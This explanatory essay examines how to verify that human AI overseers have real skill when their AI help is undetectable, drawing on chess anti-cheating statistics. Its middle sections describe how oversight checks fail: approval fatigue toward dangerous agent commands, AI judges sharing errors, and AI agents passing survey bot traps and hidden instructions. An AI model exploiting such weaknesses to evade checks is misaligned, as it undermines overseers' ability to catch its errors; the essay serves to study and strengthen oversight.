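# Verifying the expertise of AI overseers when AI help cannot be seen: what chess anti-cheating methods show

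## Why the skill of AI overseers is hard to check, and why chess is a useful comparison

An AI overseer is a person whose judgement others rely on to grade, correct, approve or stop an AI system. Overseers who grade are usually called evaluators. Overseers are hired for expertise they claim to have, in areas such as contract law, organic chemistry or server administration. AI systems can now do much of the same work, and if an overseer secretly hands a task to one, nobody may be able to tell the result from honest work. The employer then doesn't know whether the overseer did the work, or even whether they could have done it.

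Competitive chess began to face a version of this problem about twenty years ago, when programs stronger than the world champion became cheap enough for any player to own. Chess officials have since tried statistical models of play, numerical thresholds, disciplinary rules and metal detectors. How much of this applies to AI oversight depends on what overseers do in their daily work and on the reasons for believing they can do it.

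### What overseers do

The most familiar job is rating answers. At the data company Surge AI, according to Contrary Research, annotators compare several answers to one question, record which is better and explain why. Developers then train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI projects that can involve ten thousand contractors or more, some of whom read real ChatGPT conversations and check the replies for flattery. Much of the money now goes to people with credentials. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) lists lawyers, doctors and PhD holders among the graders, and puts one supplier's annualised revenue from this work at nearly $1 billion.

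Other evaluators write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who lost her marketing work to AI, did this for the data company Mercor. As 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) tells it, she and several hundred others made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then spelled out in detail what made it ideal. One task took hours. The criteria go straight into training. In the notation of *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

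$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. A rater who misjudges one answer spoils one data point. A rubric writer who includes a wrong criterion tilts the reward for every answer the model ever tries on that question, so rubric writing is probably where a lack of skill does the most damage per hour.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, also need people to mark answers or check the answer key. A growing number of people oversee AI agents, which run commands and edit files for users and stop to ask permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who work with such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, even though a command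 can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. When the company inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this "approval fatigue" as a known weakness across the industry. Anthropic published the result to argue for an automated reviewer, and the testers were working in a mock environment where they had nothing to lose. The result is also mostly about attention, which overseers clearly need as well as skill, since many of the testers could presumably have recognised the command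 as dangerous had they read it.

The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The duty applies to one large group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Article 26 does not prescribe a test of competence.

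### How people show that they have the skill

Overseers mostly report their own expertise, and someone checks part of what they say. According to Contrary Research, Mercor's applicants talk to an AI interviewer for about 20 minutes. Katya's interviewer asked sensible questions about her CV, and she then had to accept a background check and monitoring software on her computer. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, sought experts with at least three years of practice and drew about 61% of them from leading Chinese universities. *M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific claims, recruited its 92 "domain experts" through the crowdwork site Prolific, using filters for graduate degrees in fields such as medicine, nursing and science. Such filters rely largely on what participants report about themselves. The pay averaged $14 an hour, so the pool may have included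 few physicians.

Careful projects add a test:

- For *SafeTutors* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI tutors, annotators had to get about eight of ten items right. All the PhD-level annotators passed, and so did 24 of 33 crowdworkers.
- For *D2VBench* (2026), on value dilemmas, candidates needed 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test. They then labelled 50 samples and had to reach a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 against the official labels. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance: 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.)
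- For *A Good Talk Does not Look like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), on AI-made lecture videos, annotators needed seven of ten background questions. An on-screen instruction told them to use only their own knowledge, and they had to click to acknowledge it.

That click is the only defence against a candidate with a chatbot open in the next window. A few years ago this was tolerable because a chatbot would have failed a hard specialist test, but that is no longer true. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, tested AI agents on 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert in the right subfield up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. It still got 92% without web access, so a test writer gains little by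 choosing questions whose answers can't be looked up.

Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set, so a perfect score would suggest AI use rather than expertise. The experiment covered only problems with a single checkable answer, so it does not show that AI can do everything a physicist does. But a screening test with an answer key consists of that kind of problem. Using AI to answer ten questions at this level would cost a dishonest applicant around $30, less than an hour's pay at the $45 rate that attracted Katya.

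The simple traps that survey companies plant to catch bots and inattentive people do not help either. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites an experiment by Westwood in which a fairly simple AI agent got past 99.8% of them.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

Undisclosed assistance is AI help that the rules forbid or that the person does not report. Unaided skill is how well the person performs with no AI help. It is a fact about the person, while undisclosed assistance is a fact about a particular piece of work.

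Suppose a company hires two evaluators, Maria and Tom, to mark chemistry answers. Maria has a doctorate and passed the screening test honestly, but when she falls behind schedule one day, she pastes forty answers into a chatbot and submits its marks as her own. Tom lied about having a doctorate and used a chatbot to pass the test. He has since marked every answer himself, as his contract requires, but he marks badly. A perfect detector of AI help, applied to their marks, would flag Maria and clear Tom. If the company relied on the result, it would fire the only evaluator who knows chemistry.

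The same detector would correctly distinguish Tom from Maria on the screening tests, because Tom, who lacked the skill, had help on those tests, and Maria, who had the skill, worked alone. So evidence about assistance can bear on skill, but only if it concerns work that the company was using as proof of skill. Skill is also not reliable evidence about assistance. The company can't tell from Maria's ability to do chemistry whether she did it herself on Friday.

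### What it means for help to leave no trace

People who worry about undetectable AI help can mean any of three things by it, and each defeats a different kind of check.

AI help may leave no trace in the finished work. Prose can reveal it. Wu and colleagues discarded one survey response that included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". The reviewers Cox describes, who check other contractors' work for OpenAI, look for repetitive wording and machine-like punctuation. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and tell them to judge the overall pattern. But much of an overseer's output, such as a score of 7 out of 10 or a click on "approve", has no style and looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it.

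The recorded process, meaning the log of keystrokes, open windows and timings made while the person worked, may show no sign of AI help. Finishing very fast is one of the signs on the reviewers' list, and Mercor's monitoring software is presumably meant to collect more. But a person who reads the question off the screen, asks an AI on a phone and waits a plausible few minutes before typing the answer leaves few of these signs.

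Comparing a person's work with their past record may also reveal nothing. If an evaluator has been right 70% of the time for two years and is suddenly right 95% of the time, someone can ask why. But a new hire has no such history, and someone who has used AI since their first day has a history that matches their current assisted work. The chess statistics depend on this comparison more than on anything else, and it can't be made for a contractor with no trustworthy record.

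### The chess background

A chess engine is a program that scores positions and proposes moves. Engines have been able to beat the best humans since the 1990s, as the economics consultancy Oxera's *Computer move?* recounts, and the gap has grown since. An engine expresses its score in hundredths of a pawn, the least valuable piece. A score of +0.76 means that one side is about three quarters of a pawn better off. Because the engine can score every legal move, it can also measure the size of a mistake. If the best move keeps the score at +0.76 and the player chooses one worth +0.50, the move loses 26 hundredths of a pawn.

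Players' own strength has a number too, the Elo rating, which officials compute from past results. It rises with a win, by more if the opponent was stronger, and falls with a loss. Two ratings give an expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 200 points above the opponent should score about 0.76 of a point per game. Masters start at around 2200, and very strong grandmasters reach about 2700. In a 2014 magazine profile, *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, Goldowsky put the engines of the day at 3200 to 3300. If those ratings are taken at face value, a 2700 player would score roughly one point in twenty games against the engines.

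People play chess either over the board, meaning face to face, or online. Over-the-board games usually take place in a hall where officials can search players, and the world federation, FIDE, governs international play of this kind. Online players each sit alone at a computer, so their situation is much closer to that of an evaluator working from home. TIME reported in 2022 that the site Chess.com partly makes up for the lack of searches by tracking how long players take over moves and whether they switch windows.

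The use of statistics to detect cheating in chess began with a dispute during a match in autumn 2006. Veselin Topalov, who held FIDE's world title, was playing Vladimir Kramnik, who held a rival one, to unite the two. Topalov's team accused Kramnik of consulting an engine during trips to his private bathroom, and Kramnik forfeited the fifth game in protest. On 4 October, after the sixth game, Topalov's manager Silvio Danailov published what he called "coincidence statistics", the rate at which Kramnik's moves matched the first choice of the engine Fritz 9. He gave 87% for the second game and 86% for the third.

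Nobody could tell whether those numbers were as damning as they sounded, because Danailov did not state how long Fritz had thought about each move or in which mode it ran, and nobody knew how often an honest grandmaster matches an engine. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, reran the games by hand and posted the results in *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess*. He got a similar figure for the second game, 85%, but 25 of the 46 moves were basically forced, so any strong player would have found them, and the matches on the other 21 looked random. For the third game, Regan (2006) pointed out in a note of 10 October that one way of counting gave Topalov the same 86%.

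Regan found "no determinative statistical evidence" that Kramnik had cheated, and added that this did not prove he hadn't. Wenner (2016), in *Ken Regan '81*, writes that Kramnik "was later proven innocent", but Regan's test could not prove innocence.

There was still no baseline for how often an honest player of this strength would have chosen these moves. Regan spent the following years building a model to supply one. It was first shown in 2011, and FIDE came to rely on it. The model treats each position as a question on a multiple-choice exam, with the legal moves as the options. It uses no information about chess except the engine's scores, so Regan suggests in *Measuring Fidelity to a Computer Agent* that it could also apply to actual multiple-choice tests and to financial trading. He had already called modelling how closely a person follows a machine "a general AI problem" in his 2006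 *Methodology for Elista WC 2006 Testing*.

### What chess has that oversight often lacks

- An agreed scorer stronger than the players. No one disputes an engine's verdict on a grandmaster's move, at least not for long. There is no such authority on whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, which is why AI companies pay people to write rubrics in the first place.
- Ratings earned under supervision. A grandmaster's rating comes largely from years of games in front of opponents and officials. The evaluators for *M2-Verify* had on average about 2,524 approved submissions on Prolific, also a long record, but one they built up unwatched.
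- Many decisions per game. Regan prefers 200 or more positions and can work with as few as 20, according to Goldowsky. A rubric writer whose tasks take hours might need months to produce as many. People who approve agent actions decide dozens or hundreds of times a day, but nearly every prompt is harmless and the answer is nearly always yes, so most of those decisions are as uninformative as Kramnik's forced moves.
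- A clear ban on help. A chess player may not consult an engine for even one move. Mercor's contracts are nearly as strict about language models. Elsewhere the line is blurry: for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 paid fact-checkers could use AI tools to look things up but "must not exclusively rely on AI". With a rule like that, even a complete recording of someone's screen might not settle whether they broke it.

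## Undisclosed AI use among evaluators, and when it does harm

Most of the evidence on secret AI use by people paid for their judgement concerns crowd workers, who do small online tasks for about a dollar each. The first well-known estimate came in June 2023 from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). In that study, 44 workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for such tasks, earned a dollar for each medical abstract they condensed into about 100 words. The instructions did not mention AI.

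Veselovsky and colleagues trained a classifier to detect AI-written summaries among their final 46, using 128 summaries that people had written for an earlier study of the same task and 320 written by ChatGPT. In tests the classifier was right 99% of the time. It rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not AI-written and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be, which gives the published range of 33–46%. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 20% to 61%. Keystroke logs provide some support for the ratings, because workers had typed five of the summaries straight into the box and the classifier rated all five as human.

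A larger experiment the next month showed how much estimates of AI use depend on how it is measured. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the same task to 720 workers on Prolific. The workers were split into nine groups, which differed in whether the instructions asked them to avoid AI and whether the page made copying difficult. In the group with no request and no obstacle, the classifier estimated AI use at 27.6%, while 15.8% admitted to it in a questionnaire afterwards. There was hard evidence, such as stray text from ChatGPT's web page or an impossibly short working time, for 10.9% of that group. Across all nine groups, 31 workers left hard evidence, and only 11 of them admitted using AI.

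Asking people to stop using AI helped a little. A direct request lowered the classifier's estimate of AI use to 24.0%, and the same request with the abstract shown as an image lowered it to 15.9%. These estimates are three years old, but a 2026 overview, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, still puts reported AI use in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third.

A figure of 45%, also from Prolific, needs more care. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025), which uses "LLM pollution" for any AI involvement in online tasks meant to measure people's own responses, reports "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions. The paper's more detailed account shows that 45% of the participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question.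 Some of the answers obviously came from an AI, but people who draft in another window also paste, so the 45% may include participants who didn't use AI.

The main study blocked copying and pasting, and 4.7% of participants tried anyway. It also included an instruction in white text, which people can't see but software can read, and 1.6% of participants (16 people) gave the keyword it specified. Only 2 of those 16 also got a low score from an automated bot check, so the two checks mostly caught different people. Several participants who had passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers.

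For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, rather than workers, between August 2025 and March 2026. Most worked in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen answers they thought were AI-written. One such answer in a career was enough for a researcher to be counted, so 44% is not the share of answers that seemed AI-written. The rate was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, perhaps just because they had run more studies.

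The survey also measures suspicion more than use. Of the 44, 28 relied on an AI-like writing style and 28 on unusually fast completion, while only nine were told by workers. The survey is still closer to AI oversight than the summarising experiments are, since 58 of the 100 had used crowds to evaluate AI models' outputs. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

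### Software that does the whole job

Getting AI help with an answer is different from letting an AI agent do the entire task. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) criticize alarming estimates for mixing up the two. They also distinguish between an agent that fills in a survey when given the link and one that maintains its own account on a platform for months, which is much harder to do unnoticed.

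Two 2026 measurements of automated responding in online surveys disagree sharply. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,200 respondents recruited through ten platforms. It flagged 11–16% of those on MTurk as automated, but 1% or fewer on every other platform, and even the flagged responses looked more like those of scripted bots than of a language model. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of participants who failed its AI tests ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms. People who took the tests in person failed 2.4% of the time.

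Part of the gap probably comes from differences in who took part and what counted as a hit. Gordon's team recruited people with high approval ratings. Chen's team counted failed tests, and a distracted person at home may fail more often than a volunteer in a room with an experimenter.

The Gordon study also has a conflict of interest. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study, employs two of its authors and built the detector. In a trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 AI-completed and 124 human-completed surveys. Sean Westwood, whose own agent got past nearly all the usual checks, objects that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific has not released the tool. Neither result shows how often genuine account holders quietly ask a chatbot, though Gordon and colleagues found evidence that some do, especially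 on open-ended or difficult questions.

Rates of full automation may be low partly because agents are expensive and difficult to run, but they are becoming cheaper and easier to use. In early 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues ran nine agents through one survey 40 times each and compared them with 3,242 people (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). Three agents used free models on one powerful desktop computer, so each completed survey cost only the electricity. The other six cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey, while the human participants earned £0.75.

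Every agent failed at least one check, but they failed different ones. A bot-scoring service caught two commercial agents on every run, a log of paste attempts caught two others, and the free agents always followed one particular hidden instruction. Written answers separated agents from people best, but many evaluators submit only scores and clicks, so this result is of limited use to their employers. On timing, the free agents were closer to people than the commercial ones were. The result for written answers also compares averages over many runs, so it does not show that a reader could identify a single AI-written answer.

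### Experts at data companies

It is unclear how far these rates apply to lawyers and chemists. Their tasks can take hours, so they have more to gain by handing the work to an AI. But they are also better paid, and companies such as Mercor monitor their workers' computers. Published rates for credentialed evaluators at Mercor, Scale AI or Surge AI are hard to find, and the evidence so far is anecdotal.

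The most concrete case is Scale AI's "Bulba Experts", a programme meant to have experts in relevant fields train Google's AI systems. According to Futurism, which cites internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included "GPT-generated thought processes" and gibberish, and many of the people who submitted it still got paid. It is unclear how much of it came from real experts.

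AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Scale AI's Outlier platform. Buyers work under someone else's name, so the person who does the grading may not be the person who passed the screening, whether or not an AI is involved.

A forum user, Infrapink, reposted part of an article about AI trainers who use AI for their tasks. One trainer, under the pseudonym Bob, did so at Outlier and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did the same, partly by looking through random screenshots of their desktops. This account deserves little weight because it is anonymous and second-hand. Cox's reporting on the contractors whom OpenAI's suppliers fired is firmer evidence, but the firings include only people whom a reviewer noticed.

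### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An evaluator who relays an AI's verdicts may submit accurate grades, but the employer could buy those directly from an AI for far less. A company that pays a person usually wants a check that doesn't share the blind spots of the AI being evaluated. If that person secretly passes the work to another AI, the company loses that check without knowing it.

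AI models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from rival companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for models having the same maker. Some of this overlap may come from the questions rather than the models, since a question can have one wrong option that tempts people as well.

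Kim and colleagues then had one model judge the others, using its own answers as the key. When another model made the same mistake as the judge, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct, so it overrated most models weaker than itself. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of this similarity that allows for accuracy. The allowance matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions just by chance. Their measure, CAPA, is

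$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement to expect from two independent models of the same accuracy. It reads like Cohen's kappa, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation arises because better models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge, which is still substantial. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model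 had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models of varying ability and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A more capable secret assistant may therefore be less independent.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one errs, the other also errs about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

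A panel of such judges holds less information than its size suggests. With $n$ judges and an average error correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the panel is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

independent judges. The three frontier models come out at 1.4. Ten smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, come out at 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were worth about 2.2, and all nine were wrong together on 51 items where independent judges would have managed less than one. If ten evaluators grade the same answer and most of them privately consult a chatbot, their agreement is worth about as little.

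Shared errors also appear in AI systems other than chatbots and in tasks other than picking the better answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found them in rubric grading, even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are harder to interpret, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, whether or not they reason alike.

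Undisclosed AI use can harm training as well as grading. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones and found that the larger models improved more on tasks where the two initially made different mistakes. If human labels work the same way, an evaluator who relays an AI's answers gives the model less new information.

### How suggestions shift human judgement

These experiments compare AI models with one another, but most evaluators who use AI presumably read its answer and then decide for themselves. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this kind of use in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They recruited 410 people on Prolific to label excerpts from recorded community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some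 groups worked without AI, and others saw labels suggested by an AI model.

The human majority backed 40% of GPT-4's labels when annotators could not see them and 81–87% when they could, depending on how the suggestions appeared. One theme, that people had based their vaccine decision on data, went from 4 occurrences to 19. Annotators with suggestions worked no faster but reported more confidence. They failed simple comprehension questions no more often, so they had not stopped reading.

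Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels, was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone. The same model scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who used the second set of labels as the human standard would have badly overestimated the model.

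In a rough comparison from the same experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people (0.47 and 0.44). The task was subjective, so the human labels were not necessarily better, and specialists might resist suggestions more than crowd workers did. But preference ratings and judgements of tone are also subjective, and developers often want them to show what people think.

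### The case for letting evaluators use AI

A ban on AI can make the work worse. In the Prolific experiment, summaries classified as AI-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, against 31.2% for those classified as human-written. Explicitly asking people not to use AI lowered the share of keywords by about 6 points even among the summaries classified as human-written. Perhaps the classifier missed AI help in some of the other groups' summaries. Either way, an employer that bans AI and then pays bonuses for quality will tend to reward people who ignore the ban. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating AI use with cheating.

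The argument doesn't depend on keyword counts in summaries, which are weak evidence about expert grading. Frontier models picked the better answer in more than 90% of Hossain's general pairs, and plenty of human raters would do worse alone. An evaluator checking forty citations in an afternoon will probably catch more false ones with an AI that can search for them. Overseers in real deployments will also have such tools, so testing them without AI may measure their performance in a situation that never arises.

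The main counterargument is that a weaker judge can still improve a verdict if it makes different mistakes from the other judges. Hossain and colleagues tested this with AI models. On 300 pairs of answers about safety, where even the frontier models struggled, a majority vote of six frontier and five much smaller models was right 71.3% of the time. A vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68.0% of the time. On the general pairs, the three strong models alone did better, at 93.3% against 91.5%. These differences are small, but they suggest that an unaided person helps most where the AI is unreliable, and may only add noise where it is nearly always right.

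Disclosure resolves part of the conflict. An employer that knows which model an evaluator consulted can avoid having related models grade each other, ask for the person's own verdict first, or discount agreement between people who used the same tool. It can't do any of this if it doesn't know about the help. That is a reason to make honest reporting low-risk, and firing everyone who admits to using AI discourages such reporting.

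### Three things an employer might certify

Much of the disagreement about bans on AI use comes from different ideas of what the evaluator is for. An employer could certify that a person judges well alone, notices when an AI is wrong, or reaches accurate verdicts when working with an AI.

A simple model shows how far apart these can be. Take a task with two possible verdicts, in which the person sees the AI's verdict and either accepts or reverses it. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that the person corrects, and $f$ the share of its correct verdicts that the person wrongly reverses. The accuracy of the pair is then

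$$T = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,c$$

Suppose the AI is right 92% of the time. Someone with no skill can score 92% by accepting everything it proposes. Someone who catches half of its errors and spoils 2% of its correct verdicts raises the score to 94.2%. If the same person spoils 5% of them, the score drops to 91.4%, which is worse than the AI alone. The employer can therefore learn almost nothing about the human from a joint score in the low nineties. To learn $c$, the employer has to look at cases where the AI was wrong, which here are only 8 in 100 unless the employer plants more.

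Unaided skill is also an incomplete guide to whether an evaluator will catch the AI's errors. A person who is right 80% of the time alone, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, should catch about 80% of its errors. If both tend to get the same hard cases wrong, the share will be lower, though that overlap might also help to expose people who relay an AI's answers. The estimate also assumes that the person forms a view before reading the AI's, which few evaluators will do unless the software requires it.

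People who write benchmark answer keys, or whose ratings serve as the human standard for a model, need to be able to do the work without AI help. They also need to have actually done the work in question that way, which no certificate can prove. Anyone who has to step in when the AI is unavailable or under suspicion also needs unaided skill.

Approving an agent's commands or reviewing its code requires skill at catching AI errors. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command even though many presumably knew enough to reject it, so a programming exam would have been a poor predictor of who would refuse. The competence the EU's AI Act requires of overseers probably includes this skill at catching errors. Rubric writers who start from an AI's draft also need it, and applying it is difficult because the criterion they are most likely to miss is one the draft leaves out.

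For routine fact-checking, and for grading where only the correctness of the grade matters, the joint accuracy of the person and the AI is enough, and a ban on AI has little point. The certificate should name the AI as well as the person. When the developer replaces the model, both $a$ and the kinds of mistakes that remain will change, so the person's ability to catch them needs measuring again. That ability may also have declined, if regular reliance on AI erodes skill.

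## How move-matching and expected-performance models work

Move-matching, the method Danailov used against Kramnik, counts how many of a player's moves are an engine's first choice. Anyone with a laptop can do this in an evening, but the count alone gives no baseline for honest play. Regan's expected-performance model provides one by predicting how often an honest player of a given strength would choose each move in each position. Only matches in excess of that prediction count as evidence of help.

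### Why raw match rates mislead

The match rate rises only modestly with skill. Regan, in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, puts the expected rate at 39% for a player rated 1400 and 61% for one rated 2800, which is world-champion level. If a fifth of positions have a forced or obvious best move, the rates on the rest are about 25% and just over 50%. The standard deviation from luck alone is about 5 matches in 100, which is as much as the expected rate changes over some 300 rating points.

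The positions a player faces can affect the engine-matching rate more than the player's skill does. In *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, Regan (2013) reports that the grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched the engine on 69.1% of his moves at a 2012 tournament but scored only 3.5 points out of 9. A typical 2700-rated player would have matched 61.7% in the same positions, but less than 47% in positions from Stockfish's games in a tournament between engines. The choice of games can therefore shift one player's expected rate by 15 percentage points, while the average rates of players rated 2800 and 2000 differ by only 12. Regan concludes that a fixed rule such as "70% matching means a sanction" can't work.

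Opening moves also inflate the rate. Strong players memorise long sequences that engines also rate highly, so a match there shows only that the player has studied. For this reason, Regan's model skips the first eight moves of each game. David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro, computer scientists at the University of Kent, built a tree of 87 million known positions to find where each game became original.

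Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015), in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, searched games in which they were confident nobody had cheated for ones that a match count would wrongly flag. The details here come from a blog summary, chess-brabo's *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015). The sample held 120,000 games, 70,000 from before 1950 and the rest from 1950 to 2005. A quick engine search picked out the suspicious games, and deeper searches narrowed these down to 250. In one of them, played in New York in 1889, Max Weiss left known theory after six moves and then played 26 engine-perfect moves in a row, compared with ten in a row by Paul Morphy in 1857.

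Barnes and Hernandez-Castro concluded that the moves of a single game are generally unsafe as evidence of cheating. They searched for extreme games, so their results show that honest players sometimes play perfectly, but not how often. Accusers also select extreme games, because people don't complain about games in which their opponent played like a human. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) still cites Barnes and Hernandez-Castro's paper for this kind of selection effect.

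A fixed set of moves has no single correct match rate. An engine's top choice can change as it searches deeper, and a program that splits its work across several processor threads can choose different moves on two identical runs. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* (Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta) lists several engines' results on one player's 104 moves at a 2007 tournament, including match rates of 71% with one engine and 88% with another. A suspicious opponent watching the screen may also count a match if the played move appears at the top at any point in the search.

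Finally, move-matching counts a move one hundredth of a pawn worse than the engine's choice as a miss, just like a blunder that loses a whole pawn. Regan and colleagues point out that such a tiny difference may be the engine's own error. The average loss per move avoids this problem and also separates players better. In Regan's 2013 figures, it more than doubles, from 0.048 pawns for players rated 2800 to 0.105 for those rated 2000, while the match rate falls by only a fifth. But a player who steers for quiet positions will have a low average loss without being especially strong, so this measure also needs a baseline for the positions.

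An evaluator's agreement with a chatbot needs the same kind of baseline, because any two competent evaluators will agree on answers that are clearly right or wrong.

### Screening

The first of the two stages in Regan's system is a deliberately crude screen. The software counts how often a player's moves match the engine's, adds up the losses on the other moves, and compares both with the average for players of the same rating. The result is a Raw Outlier Index on which 50 is the expected value and 5 is one standard deviation. Regan chose this scale to match the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which has the same mean and standard deviation.

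A score from 40 to 60 is normal. In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022), 65 is an amber alert, 70 is orange and 75 is red. These levels are three, four and five standard deviations above expectation. If scores followed a perfect bell curve, honest players would reach them about once in 740, 32,000 and 3.5 million performances, respectively. Regan prefers at least 100 positions, usually four games' worth. The scores can be ready within an hour of the end of play.

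Screening does not account for how difficult the games were. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s received a screening score of 75 despite winning only 4 points out of 9. Prize events produce about 100,000 player-performances a year, so if scores followed a perfect bell curve, a 75 without cheating would occur roughly once in 35 years. Regan cites this case as a natural outlier. If he is right, the player was either extremely lucky or, more likely, faced many easy decisions, which raised the score.

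For this reason, Regan treats a high index as grounds for watching someone more closely or for running the full test, which takes hours of computing per game. He writes that the full test most often shows that the player faced more forcing positions than usual. A player with an index above 65 often turns out to be in the normal range.

### The full model, step by step

The full test uses the model from Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). An engine first scores every reasonable legal move in each position. In the 2011 version, this took six to eight hours per game on one processor core. Regan and Haworth left out opening moves, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

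The next step is to turn scores into losses. If the best move has value $v_1$ and another has value $v_i$, the obvious loss is $v_1 - v_i$. But in more than 150,000 games, Regan and Haworth found that people play less precisely as the gap between the two sides grows, so a fifth of a pawn matters less to someone who is already well ahead. They therefore shrink the losses in lopsided positions. When both values favour the player, the scaled loss is

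$$\delta_i = \ln(1+v_1) - \ln(1+v_i)$$

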